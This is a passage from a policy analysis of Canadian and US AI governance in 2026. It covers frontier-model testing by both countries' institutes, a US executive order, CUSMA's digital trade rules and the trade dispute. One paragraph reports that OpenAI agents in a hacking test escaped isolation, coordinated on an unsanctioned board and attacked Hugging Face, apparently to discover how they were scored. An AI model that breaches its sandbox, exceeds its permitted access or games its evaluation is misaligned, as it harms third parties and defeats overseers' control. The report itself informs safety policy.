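American officials can add that the US already makes companies answer for harm. People can sue, and states can try different rules and copy the ones that work. Companies can also change course faster than legislators. OpenAI rewrote its reporting policy within days of the Ottawa meeting, while the Canadian regulator will need a year or more after Parliament creates it. If every country wrote its own chatbot rules, small companies would struggle to follow them all, and the large companies that Canada worries about would cope best.

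The Canadian reply is that OpenAI moved quickly only after eight people had died and a government had embarrassed it. Before that, a private company had decided alone how much danger to the residents of a Canadian town justified a phone call. It may have decided in good faith, but nobody in Canada could question the threshold beforehand. A regulator could inspect the procedures before anyone is hurt, whereas a lawsuit comes too late for the victims and requires their families to prove what happened inside a foreign company.

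The Canadian argument is better in this case, provided that the Commission sets a threshold for reporting and checks how many reports turn out to be wrong. A public standard doesn't have to be strict, and could even require companies to report less than they do now.

US protections are stronger than Canadian politicians sometimes suggest, and Canada's are not yet as strong. In December 2026, a 15-year-old in California had a right to a crisis referral from a companion chatbot and could sue if the company had no procedure for it, while a 15-year-old in Ontario had no such right under federal law and would have to wait for Parliament to finish with Bill C-34. Canada's minister in charge of AI had also aimed to regulate less than his predecessors, and neither his privacy bill nor Miller's online safety bill covers most AI systems.

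The two federal governments differ more over who should make the rules for adults. The Canadian government wants a national regulator that can inspect companies and fine them before anyone sues. The US government has proposed no equivalent and is trying to stop the states from making their own rules.

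## Safety: testing and restricting the most capable models

Neither of the Canadian bills would stop a company from releasing a model that can break into a power company's computers. Governments treat that as a separate problem, which they call safety or, increasingly, security. They are mainly concerned about cyberattacks, biological misuse and loss of control.

A model that can find an unknown flaw in common software and write the code to exploit it gives an ordinary criminal some of the abilities of an expert. A model with enough information about biology could help someone with little training make a dangerous pathogen, including by solving laboratory problems that textbooks leave out.

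People can lose control of AI systems even when no criminal is involved. In July 2026, OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks autonomously, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. The independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seem to have attacked mainly to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test.

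Many of the people at risk never use the model. A patient whose hospital loses its records to a hacker could not have prevented it by closing an account or changing privacy settings. The harm can also occur while a company is still testing, as it did at Hugging Face. Governments therefore want to examine a model before its developer sells it, which requires either the developer's cooperation or a law.

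Canada and the United States each have a government body for this work. Confusingly, both go by the acronym CAISI.

### The Canadian institute

The Canadian AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 with $50 million over five years, and the June strategy added another $50 million. It is an office inside the industry ministry, not a regulator. The money pays for two streams of research, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025). The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, a research charity, funds academics who propose their own projects. The National Research Council, which runs the government's laboratories, carries out projects the government chooses. By late 2025 the charity had funded ten short projects and two longer ones, and the council had started 13.

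Much of this research concerns trust rather than dangerous capabilities. The two longer projects deal with fake evidence in the courts and with models that handle minority dialects badly. The council's projects include deepfake detection and safe robots, although some cover autonomous agents and ways of testing models. A finding about dialects wouldn't have helped Canada judge in June whether Fable 5 was dangerous, though all of the research may be worth doing.

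The institute's mandate included testing from the start, but when it launched, The Logic reported that Ottawa hadn't decided whether to seek to assess models before release. The institute has since joined tests with other countries' institutes, including one of how models perform in different languages, to which it contributed Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. At the end of 2025, the ministry cited a memorandum with Cohere on safety research and testing. It did not mention a similar agreement with an American laboratory, or any power to demand a model or delay its release.

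Companies can also sign a voluntary code on advanced generative AI, which the government launched in 2023. Signatories promise, among other things, to assess a system's risks and test it for misuse. By December 2025 the code had 46 signatories, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Appearance before the Standing Committee on Science and Research* (2025). The government meant the code as a stopgap until Parliament passed the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, but the bill lapsed and the code remains in place.

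Canada has no binding rule for frontier models. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada lists only the code, the institute and some advisory councils under the heading of responsible AI. General laws apply, so a person who uses a model to break into someone's computer commits a crime under the Criminal Code. But no Canadian law requires a developer to check whether its model could help with such a break-in, or to tell the government what it finds.

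Ottawa is putting more money into one research group than into the institute. Solomon described Canada's role in AI safety as "very leading" because of a $150 million investment in the work of Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal computer scientist, according to The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026). Germany is also investing in LawZero, Bengio's non-profit. Bengio wants to build an AI with no goals of its own that estimates whether an action would be harmful, so that it could check other systems. If that works, every country will benefit, but in the meantime it gives Canada no say over the models that American companies release.

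### The US center

The US center began as the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration announced in November 2023. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. He also told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, which could include Canadian rules for the frontier models it tests for the US government.

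The center no longer has "safety" in its name, but it still tests models. On 5 May 2026 it announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses the center. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continue in renegotiated form, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

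Developers often give the center a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed, because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to carry it out. If testers saw only refusals, they could judge the safeguards but not what an attacker could do after jailbreaking the model or stealing its weights. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

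All of this depends on the companies' consent, and the center can't block a release. The public also learns little about the tests because the 2024 agreements didn't provide for transparency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The United States used to have a stronger rule. An order President Biden signed in 2023 required developers to give the government their safety test results, as Hemmadi noted. Trump repealed the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office.

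### The executive order of June 2026

Trump signed a replacement of sorts, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It gives a central role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The agency's director uses a classified benchmark to decide whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model".

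The developer of such a model can then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government and the developer can choose those partners together. The public could wait longer than 30 days, because the partners get access first. A draft that Trump rejected in May would have given the government 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

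The benchmark measures only hacking ability, so the order would not cover a model that knows a worrying amount about biology but is mediocre at hacking, although the US center could still test it. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a shift from safety, meaning giving AI systems human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks.

Developers can decline to take part. The order rules out using its section on frontier models to create a mandatory licence or preclearance. The Congressional Research Service warned that voluntary participation could leave gaps if a major developer stayed out or if 30 days proved too short. Lawyers for the companies, by contrast, predicted in Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the voluntary steps could "harden into de facto compliance expectations".

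Events soon supported the lawyers. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department made Anthropic block its foreign users. The department didn't need the order because it used export-control law, which the order's ban on mandatory licences doesn't limit. By the time the controls ended, Anthropic had promised the government earlier access to its future models. A company will find it hard to refuse a voluntary request from a government that can cut off its foreign customers the same evening.

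The White House finished the details of the scheme by its 1 August deadline but wouldn't disclose them or say who had seen them or when companies would start, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the document was still unpublished on 10 September. Some secrecy makes sense, since a developer who knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it. But Canadian officials can't tell from public documents which models the NSA has examined or how it decides.

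### One model, from test to release

Suppose a San Francisco company trains a model that is exceptionally good at finding software flaws and wants to sell it in both countries.

| Step | United States | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| The company tests the model | California requires a published safety plan and reports of serious incidents | No legal duty, only the voluntary code |
| Government experts inspect it | The US center and the NSA, if the company agrees | The Canadian institute, if the company agrees |
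| Trusted partners get it early | The company and US officials can choose them together | Canadians get it if the company, or the company and US officials, include them |
| The company puts it on sale | It needs no approval, but the White House can ask it to wait | It needs no approval |
| Someone discovers a serious danger | Commerce can order the company to cut off foreigners | Ottawa can stop using the model and warn others |

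The US government can restrict this model despite having no standing right to inspect it first. If officials suspected the company of hiding a dangerous ability, they couldn't require a test under the June order, but they could threaten the company's foreign sales.

US officials' power over sales to Americans is less certain because export controls apply to foreigners. If a company could check its users' nationality, which Anthropic couldn't do in June, it might keep selling Americans a model that the government considered too dangerous for Canadians. To restrict a domestic release, officials would have to rely on persuasion, as they did with OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

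The binding American rule in the table is a state law, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which has applied since January 2026. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that a class action over the Hugging Face attack relies on it. The act is a disclosure law, so it doesn't let California veto a release. The Trump administration wants Congress to override state laws of this kind.

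Canada has the weaker position at almost every step. The Canadian institute can ask the company for a copy of the model, but the company loses nothing by refusing. Canada's cyber security centre can get access as a customer, as it did with Mythos Preview in June, but only on the seller's terms. Canada would have somewhat more control if the developer were Cohere, because the institute already has an agreement with that company and the federal cabinet could put the model on Canada's export control list. The listing would restrict exports but not Cohere's sales within Canada.

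Canadians still benefit from American testing. If the US center finds a weakness and the company fixes it before launch, Canadian customers get the fixed model too. But the Americans decide what to test for and don't have to share the results.

### Paris, February 2025

The public disagreement over safety goes back to the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. Vice President Vance told the other leaders he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety. He warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry" and said that "America cannot and will not accept" other governments tightening their rules on American technology companies.

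Canada signed the AI Action Summit's closing statement, as did China and Japan, but the United States and Britain didn't. In the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, the signatories praised earlier summits for their work on safety, noted the voluntary commitments companies had made there, and promised to keep working on transparency and on AI's risks to reliable information. The statement didn't oblige Canada to test or restrict any AI models.

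Whether a government signed the statement is a poor measure of its concern for safety. Britain refused, complaining that the statement dealt too lightly with national security, and its AI Security Institute is one of the most active state testers of frontier models. Canada also signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty that week, but the United States had already signed it in September 2024 under Biden, according to BetaKit's *Canada looks to strike balance between AI innovation and regulation*.

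### Trump's autumn

President Trump's language on AI risk changed several times in the autumn of 2026. On 14 September he called fears that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Two weeks later he hosted the heads of the big AI companies, and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. They agreed to monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, accept independent audits, and have a board-level committee review the results. The White House announced no means of enforcement. Duball reported that Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

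On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). In early November Trump told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

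Trump's later remarks can be reconciled. By November he accepted that AI was dangerous enough to warrant government attention, but not that companies should be bound by a standing law. He preferred to let them police themselves and to catch people who misuse their products. "I believe we are going to nab them," he said in September, naming the FBI and the CIA among the agencies that would do it. This could work against criminals, but it is a poor answer to loss of control, because there may be no criminal to catch when a company's own AI agents attack someone during a test.

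### Canada's partners and pledges

Solomon gathered ministers from like-minded countries on 18 September to discuss AI safety, and three days later Carney signed a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at the United Nations. Canada's prime minister also proposed a "technology stability" board to regulate AI. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Carney once chaired. That board coordinates the world's financial regulators but has no legal power of its own, so its standards take effect only when members adopt them at home. Solomon said he had discussed an AI safety organization with his foreign counterparts, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026).

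When a reporter asked whether Canada was leading these efforts, Solomon pointed to the proposed chatbot rules and the money for Bengio. *Minister shares concerns about 'frontier of AI'* (Jäger, 2026) reports that in November he voiced concern about the "frontier of AI", then said the government's priority was "the safety of our kids, ourselves, our privacy, and our data". He answered a question about safety mostly with policies on trust. Those policies are popular and may be good, but under the chatbot bill nobody would test whether a model can attack a power grid.

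Canada's agreement with Britain on 13 October was probably the most practical step. The two countries have worked together on AI safety since 2024. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026), they will develop compatible security standards, share more information (through Five Eyes channels when it is sensitive), and hold regular exchanges on what frontier models can do and how to test them. They will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

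"Explore" is a weak commitment, but this is where Canada has the most to gain. A few Canadian specialists who spent a year with the British testers would learn things the institute can't easily learn on its own. But the agreement doesn't entitle Canada to see any model. Britain itself depends on developers' cooperation for access, and a company that gives Britain access to a model may not want Canada to see the results.

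On 9 November Canada announced that it had joined the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, with France, Norway, Finland, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Ten companies signed too, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. They promised to allow some independent testing, give early warning of problems, and shut down systems that go wrong, according to *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Scott, 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

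The declaration's obvious weakness is enforcement, which Global News questioned in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* Still, if OpenAI refused to let an independent tester examine a model, Canadian officials could cite the company's own promise in the declaration. They couldn't do that with Google, although Google accepted independent audits in the White House agreement six weeks earlier. The two agreements' commitments overlap a good deal, so the American absence from Paris had more to do with who would oversee the companies than with whether anyone should test their models.

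### Does Canada regulate for safety?

In 2026 the United States did more than Canada to test and restrict frontier models, despite speeches suggesting that Canada regulates AI for safety and the United States refuses to. Washington forced one model off the market because of what it might help people do, persuaded another company to hold back a model, and had testing agreements with five leading developers. Canada did none of these things and had no legal power to force a model off the market.

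The American actions hardly amount to regulation, however. A regulator normally publishes a rule, applies it to every company and gives reasons for its decisions. Commerce acted in June through a private letter that gave no details of the danger, and the NSA's threshold is secret. A developer can't be sure in advance what would get its next model restricted, and a foreign customer knows even less. The Trump administration also repealed the one federal rule that had required developers to hand over their test results.

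The American approach is faster. The NSA can revise a classified benchmark as models improve, and Commerce acted in one evening, while a legislature might take years to update a threshold. But a law can leave the technical details to an agency and still guarantee it the right to inspect. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, goes further, arguing that only "robust legal liability, regulation" and an end to the race between developers will reduce the risks.

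Canadian ministers could answer that a frontier law of their own would achieve little, because American companies build nearly all the models it would cover. The European Union has the same problem, but its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks if they sell in Europe, wherever they are based. Canada is a much smaller market, though, so a developer that disliked a Canadian rule might launch late there or not at all.

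A narrower rule would carry less of that risk. Ottawa could require any company that sells a frontier model to the federal government to show the Canadian institute its safety test results. The company would already have run most of the tests, so complying would take little extra work. The institute would need people who can judge the results, and it could use its extra $50 million to hire them.

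## Partnership: trade rules, tariffs and other allies

A rule that covered only companies selling to the federal government would also have a legal advantage, because CUSMA's digital chapter doesn't apply to government purchases and the United States couldn't use it to challenge the rule. Other parts of Canada's plan for sovereign AI are more open to challenge under the treaty. The embassy asked for more partnership during a trade dispute, no more than four days after President Trump ordered new tariffs on Canada.

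### What more partnership could consist of

At present the partnership consists mainly of Canadians buying American services. American companies already take most of Canada's cloud spending, and the American AI Exports Program exists to sell more. American companies also build in Canada, partly because power is cheap there. Meta has committed C$13 billion to a single data centre in Alberta, more than six times the C$2 billion that Ottawa committed to compute, according to *Canada's AI Playbook* from the Council on Foreign Relations. Tiran Rahimian Bajgiran, a legal scholar writing in Policy Options, thinks the large operators depend enough on Canadian electricity, especially Quebec's, to give Canada some leverage over them.

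The two countries have long had close research ties, but mostly through universities and companies. Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto and Yoshua Bengio's in Montreal did much of the work behind modern AI. American firms then turned it into products, often by buying Canadian ventures or hiring people trained in Canada, so a Canadian minister might not want more partnership of that kind.

The two governments work together on defence through NORAD, their joint command that watches for aircraft and missiles approaching North America, and they share intelligence through Five Eyes. *Canada eyes trade deal with Trump within two weeks* (Percival, 2026) reports that on 2 December Mark Wiseman, Canada's ambassador in Washington, listed defence, NORAD, energy and supply chains, but not AI, as fields where cooperation continues.

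Joint testing of frontier models is the least developed part of the partnership. The Canadian institute and the US center have belonged to the same international network of testing bodies since November 2024, but the center makes its main testing agreements with companies. Washington could let Canadian specialists see the center's results before a model is released, or Commerce could promise to warn Ottawa before the next cut-off. Either would give Canada something it can't buy from an American supplier.

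Neither would need a new treaty. In CUSMA, the three countries have already agreed to try to share their experience of digital regulation and work together against malicious code. They also agreed to consider setting up a forum for such matters. Because they committed only to trying and considering, the treaty permits this kind of cooperation but doesn't guarantee it.

### CUSMA's digital chapter

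Negotiators finished the digital trade chapter in 2018, before anyone sold generative AI. It doesn't mention AI or sovereignty, but four of its articles limit what Canada can require of American AI companies. The text is in the International Trade Administration's *Chapter 19 Digital Trade* (2023).

| Article | What a government may not do | Exceptions in the article |
|---|---|---|
| 19.11, data transfers | Prohibit or restrict companies from sending data abroad for their business | Measures necessary for a legitimate public policy objective |
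| 19.12, computing facilities | Require companies to use or place servers in the country as a condition of doing business there | None |
| 19.16, source code | Require access to source code, or to an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition of sale or use | Demands by a regulator or court for a specific investigation, inspection, examination or proceeding |
| 19.17, platform liability | Treat an online service as the author of other people's content when deciding who is liable for harm | Content the service helped to create, criminal law and intellectual property |

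Article 19.2 excludes government procurement from all of these articles. It also excludes information that a government holds, or that a company holds or processes on its behalf.

The exception allows a country to restrict data transfers only if the restriction isn't a disguised barrier to trade and goes no further than its purpose requires. The restriction also can't put the other country's suppliers at a competitive disadvantage by treating transfers differently only because the data cross a border. Bill C-36 would make a company assess and reduce the privacy risks before sending personal data abroad but wouldn't forbid the transfer, so Canada should have a reasonable defence.

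Canada would find it harder to defend a requirement for local servers. The equivalent article in the Pacific trade pact that includes Canada, Japan and Britain has an exception for legitimate public policy, but in a CUSMA case Canada would have to rely on the general exceptions in Article 32.1. Bot Populi's *What the USMCA Means for Data Localization* explains that Article 32.1 incorporates exceptions from a World Trade Organization agreement on services. These cover aims such as protecting health and enforcing privacy law, and a government has to show that its measure is necessary. CUSMA has a separate exception for essential security, which gives each government wide latitude to judge its own needs.

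Rahimian Bajgiran reads the source code article as allowing access only after someone has been harmed and complained, and he compares it to a treaty barring Health Canada from inspecting drug factories. But the words "inspection" and "examination" suggest that a regulator can act earlier if it has a specific case in view. Canada still couldn't make every company hand over its code before selling in the country, so he is right that the article rules out routine audits of the code in, for example, hiring software.

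Safety testing is less exposed because testers mostly run a model and study what it does, which doesn't require its source code. It's less clear whether the article protects a model's weights, because the chapter defines an algorithm as a "defined sequence of steps" and weights are numbers. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, wants to remove the doubt. In November 2025 it asked for a new AI annex to CUSMA that would stop governments from making the association's members disclose the inner workings of an AI system as a condition of selling it.

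CUSMA's platform article resembles an American law that protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post. The article fits social media better than chatbots, because a chatbot's replies come from the company's own model. The company has therefore arguably "created, or developed" them and would lose the protection, though no CUSMA panel has settled the point. Bill C-34 would in any case mostly impose duties on a company's own conduct, and those duties don't depend on treating the company as the author of someone else's words.

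Article 19.4 of the chapter forbids governments from treating foreign digital products worse than domestic ones, but it exempts subsidies, grants and government-backed loans. Ottawa can therefore fund Canadian AI companies without breaking that article.

### One cloud rule, three kinds of customer

If Ottawa's contracts required its own records to be kept in a cloud that Canadians control, an American cloud company could lose the business. CUSMA's digital chapter wouldn't help the company, because it doesn't cover government procurement or government information. CUSMA's procurement chapter wouldn't help either, because it covers only the United States and Mexico. A separate World Trade Organization agreement limits how far Canada can favour its own suppliers in federal purchasing, but it has a security exception that Ottawa could invoke for sensitive records.

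The government then extends the rule to every hospital in the country. The provinces run health care, so they would have to pass the rule themselves, or Ottawa would have to attach it to federal health funding. Canada could argue that public hospitals are buying on a government's behalf and holding records for it, but that argument is uncertain because many Canadian hospitals are separate non-profit corporations. It wouldn't work for a private clinic. The treaty problem arises once the rule binds private businesses, because the government is then no longer just choosing its own supplier.

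The rule would create two problems. If it requires servers in Canada, it conflicts with Article 19.12, which bans such requirements. A test of Canadian control could also exclude an American company that has a data centre in Quebec. Article 19.12 doesn't cover ownership, but Article 19.2 points to the chapters on investment and services, where Canada has promised to treat American companies no worse than its own, apart from listed exceptions. A control rule would be hard to reconcile with that promise.

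Canada could defend the hospital rule as necessary to protect patients' health or privacy. The United States would answer that encryption, with the hospital holding the keys, protects the records while restricting trade less. That is a fair answer for stored records, but it is weak for an AI service that Washington can order the supplier to switch off, so Canada's best argument is continuity of care. The argument would be stronger if the rule required hospitals to have a tested fallback regardless of who owned their main supplier, because American companies could then keep selling to them.

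If Ottawa covered the banks as well, part of the dispute would fall under CUSMA's chapter on financial services. That chapter has its own ban on requiring local servers, which applies only while the country's financial regulators have immediate, complete and continuing access to the data abroad. So Canada could require an American-owned bank to keep its data in Canada if Canadian regulators lacked that access, but not simply because it preferred a Canadian cloud.

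The treaty thus allows the most important part of a sovereign cloud, which is the government's own use. Some Americans consider this a loophole. ITIF, a Washington think tank, complained in *USMCA Set the World’s Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026), published three days after the story on the embassy briefing, that governments can use the procurement exclusion to get around the digital rules. ITIF acknowledged that all three countries, including the United States, require some data to be kept within their borders. If the three governments limited the exclusion to necessary and proportionate measures, Ottawa would have to justify even a sovereign cloud for its own use.

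### What Washington wants changed

In March 2026 the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, included Canada's sovereign cloud and digital sovereignty initiatives in his annual list of foreign trade barriers for the first time, according to Policy Options. Six days later, at the Hudson Institute in Washington, he indicated that Canadian digital measures, including the sovereign cloud, would be a priority in that summer's review of CUSMA.

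The trade representative's objection is in tension with the embassy's message four months later. A sovereign cloud is one of the main things Canada means by sovereign AI, so the embassy was supporting the goal while the trade representative objected to one of the main ways to reach it. The two positions are consistent only if Washington wants Canada to have sovereign AI without favouring Canadian suppliers, which is close to the definition Kratsios gave in Delhi.

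Rahimian Bajgiran sees the March catalogue as proof that industry lobbying had become government policy within four months. Its resemblance to the industry's filing suggests some influence, but Greer's office could have reached the same view by itself, and listing the cloud as a barrier isn't the same as adopting the industry's AI annex. The commentary is more persuasive about Canada's position. In May, Ottawa had no AI law in force and no public position on the digital chapter. Rahimian Bajgiran wanted it to demand confirmation that the treaty's exceptions cover rules on high-risk AI, a right to audit algorithms for labour and consumer protection, and a right for provinces to attach data conditions when they supply electricity to data centres. Without that last right, the United States could challenge such a condition as a disguised requirement for local servers.

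Canada had been making concessions. It had already given up its digital services tax and moved to block the new streaming payments, and on 17 July its Justice Department told a court that the government would also drop the original 5 per cent levy on foreign streaming services. According to Appleton's *They Already Had Almost Everything* (2026), the services had never paid that levy because they had won a stay while they appealed. Ottawa promised to replace it with about $600 million a year of public money.

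Greer said on 16 July that Canada doesn't get credit for undoing "something bad", according to Global News' *Canada doesn’t get credit for undoing ‘something bad,’ says U.S. trade czar*. If the Trump administration sees a Canadian digital rule as a wrong to be corrected, Canada gets little in return for repealing it. The same reasoning would apply to the sovereign cloud, so Ottawa has reason to keep it until the US makes a firm offer.

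Steve Verheul, Canada's former chief negotiator for CUSMA, said in *U.S. won't drop digital issues in trade talks* (Karadeglija, 2026) that Washington won't simply drop its complaints about digital sovereignty or the Online News Act. He also said that so many of the largest digital companies are American that almost any rule for large companies looks like a rule against Americans.

### The tariffs and the talks

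On 20 July, the day Ambassador Hoekstra spoke in Edmonton about working together on AI, Trump signed three proclamations imposing an extra 50 per cent tariff on certain Canadian goods. He used Section 338 of the Tariff Act of 1930, which allows a president to impose duties of up to 50 per cent on a country that discriminates against American commerce. The three complaints were about cars, alcohol and dairy, not AI.

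*Trump Imposes 50% Tariff Hike on Canadian Goods* (de Guzman, 2026) reported that the tariffs covered nearly US$20 billion of goods, or 5.2 per cent of US imports from Canada in 2025. Trump exempted energy, potash, fish and critical minerals. The tariffs applied even to goods that qualify for duty-free treatment under CUSMA, and Carney called them a violation of the agreement, CTV News' *Premiers push back against U.S. booze* (2026) reported.

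A government usually keeps to a trade agreement to protect its exporters from tariffs. In July, Canadian exporters found that compliance with CUSMA didn't protect them, which weakens the case for reading the agreement cautiously when Canada designs its AI rules. But CUSMA still covers most of the trade between the two countries, and a Canadian breach would give Washington a better justification for further tariffs than it had for these.

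When the embassy held its briefing, the two sides still had several weeks to bargain before the tariffs were to start on 19 August. A deal seemed close, and on 18 August Trump announced one and postponed the tariffs. The next day both governments claimed to have gained from the deal, as The Canadian Press' *Canada, U.S. both say they made gains in new trade deal* (2026) reported. Greer wrote that it would include "digital trade alignment". Nobody explained the phrase, which alarmed Canadian technology experts. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, took it to mean formal promises on the digital tax and streaming, where Canada had already given way.

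The deal collapsed on the night of Friday, 21 August, when Carney suspended the talks minutes before the deadline, according to CTV News' *PM Carney speaks after trade talks with U.S. break down* (2026). The tariffs took effect early the next morning. Carney promised to match them "dollar for dollar", according to AFP's *US, Canada fail to reach trade pact to avert Trump tariffs* (2026).

The two sides disagree about why the talks failed. Janice Charette, Canada's chief trade negotiator, said that on the last night the Americans were still asking Canada to repeal a rule that makes streaming services give Canadian programs prominence. Carney spoke of unacceptable "threats" to French and to Quebec culture, according to AFP's *How the French language contributed to the US-Canada trade war* (2026). Washington denies the Canadian account, as Appleton acknowledges, and Greer blamed Canada for walking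 away from a nearly finished deal. Ambassador Wiseman's view that no single issue caused the failure is probably the safest.

AI seems to have had little to do with the collapse. Geist's *Culture Off the Table?* (2026) doesn't present digital alignment as a major point of contention. The Canadian Shield Institute, which campaigns for economic sovereignty, considered AI's absence a failing. Its *We Need a Digital Strategy for the Trade War* (2026) complained that digital policy came up only when Canada was making concessions to protect its car or dairy industry.

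One American demand could have affected AI a great deal. Charette said the Americans had wanted some constraint on Canada's future trade agreements, and that it wasn't clear whether they meant consultation, approval or a veto. Her example was steel, but a general veto would also have covered the digital trade agreement Canada was negotiating with the European Union. *The 'red line' in U.S. trade talks that sets Canada apart* (Smith, 2026) reports that almost all the countries that made tariff deals with Trump gave the United States some say over their economic policies. Canada refused, and agreeing would have been hard to reconcile with its goal of governing AI on its own terms.

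Canada put retaliatory tariffs on C$27.6 billion of American goods in September. On 8 September Trump banned some Canadian products and changed the list of goods subject to the tariffs. He also ordered officials to remove US$50 billion worth of Canadian products from the schedules that federal agencies buy from, according to USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on President Trump’s Response to Canada’s Continued Retaliation* (2026). After that, the United States was in a weak position to complain that Ottawa prefers Canadian suppliers for its own cloud.

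By early December the mood had improved. In *Trump administration signals opening for Canada trade deal*, Percival (2026) quotes Greer telling Fox News on 22 November that the two sides were "fairly close on finding a landing zone". Canadian officials hoped for a preliminary agreement at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump was threatening to double the tariff on Canadian vehicles to 50 per cent on 1 January. Canada's trade minister, Dominic LeBlanc, said Ottawa would rather keep negotiating into the new year than accept a bad deal. Verheul warned that with an interim deal, Canada might make concessions before the wider CUSMA talks and still be left with permanent tariffs. Percival describes cars, steel, aluminum and lumber as obstacles, but not the sovereign cloud, which could return in the wider talks.

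### Germany, Norway and the European Union

Canada's most productive AI partnership is with Germany. The two countries formed the Sovereign Technology Alliance to share research, standards and infrastructure, and AI for All promises to extend it to like-minded countries in Europe, the Indo-Pacific and the Gulf. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the partnership had led both governments to back LawZero and the newly merged Cohere by the time Evan Solomon met his German counterpart, Karsten Wildberger, in Berlin in November.

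These are more than declarations, since researchers will have money to spend and one company now has a base in both countries. It is harder to say how much of this is due to the alliance, because Cohere and Aleph Alpha had commercial reasons to merge. The ministers emphasized common standards but did not announce any. Wildberger described the approach as "sovereignty through partnership", which sounds like the American offer, but Germany is also trying to depend less on American technology and doesn't supply most of what Canada uses.

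The agreement with Norway is less substantial. The joint statement of February 2026 does not seem to have led to any jointly funded projects yet, and the agreement would not currently help a Canadian hospital that lost its AI model.

The stakes are higher with the European Union. At a summit in Montreal in late October, Canada and the EU launched an "Alliance for the Future" and promised each other access to their cloud and AI markets, according to Geist (2026), in *The Law Bytes Podcast, Episode 281*. They also finished negotiating Canada's first standalone digital trade agreement. Officials were still checking the legal text, and Geist (2026), in *Canada’s First Digital Trade Agreement*, expected the text to stay unpublished for months. The agreement was not in force as of early December.

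Geist, the sharpest critic of this turn to Europe, argues in *Elbows Up With Europe Too* (2026) that Canada would swap one source of pressure for another, because the EU has exported its own rules for decades. Before the summit, he presented the EU's conditions for the cloud arrangement as if Washington had asked for them. Canada would keep its cloud market open to EU companies, let them compete for government contracts, and limit any "Buy Canadian" policy for sovereign cloud. The EU would set the standard for Canadian privacy law and could suspend the deal if Canada fell short. Canadian companies could bid for sensitive EU contracts only if their data centres, data and staff were in the EU and the staff were EU citizens.

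Geist (2026) argues in *What If the U.S. Demanded This?* that Canadians would be furious if the United States made that offer. CUSMA leaves Ottawa free to require a Canadian-controlled cloud for its own records, but an arrangement with Europe on these terms could take away some of that freedom.

Still, relying on American suppliers is the greater risk. American companies already supply most of Canada's cloud and models, and Washington has shown that it will cut off a model overnight. A European supplier would start with a small share of the market, so a threat to withdraw would do less damage, and having both suppliers would weaken threats from either. Geist's objection is stronger for rules than for services, because Canada can split its purchases between American and European clouds but can have only one privacy law.

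Some of Canada's other ties involve less bargaining. *Canada-U.K. digital trade is set to grow* (Smith, 2026) reports that rules under the Pacific trade pact have made it easier since 1 September for British and Canadian technology firms to do business in each other's countries. The gain is modest, but companies can already use it.

### The case for middle powers

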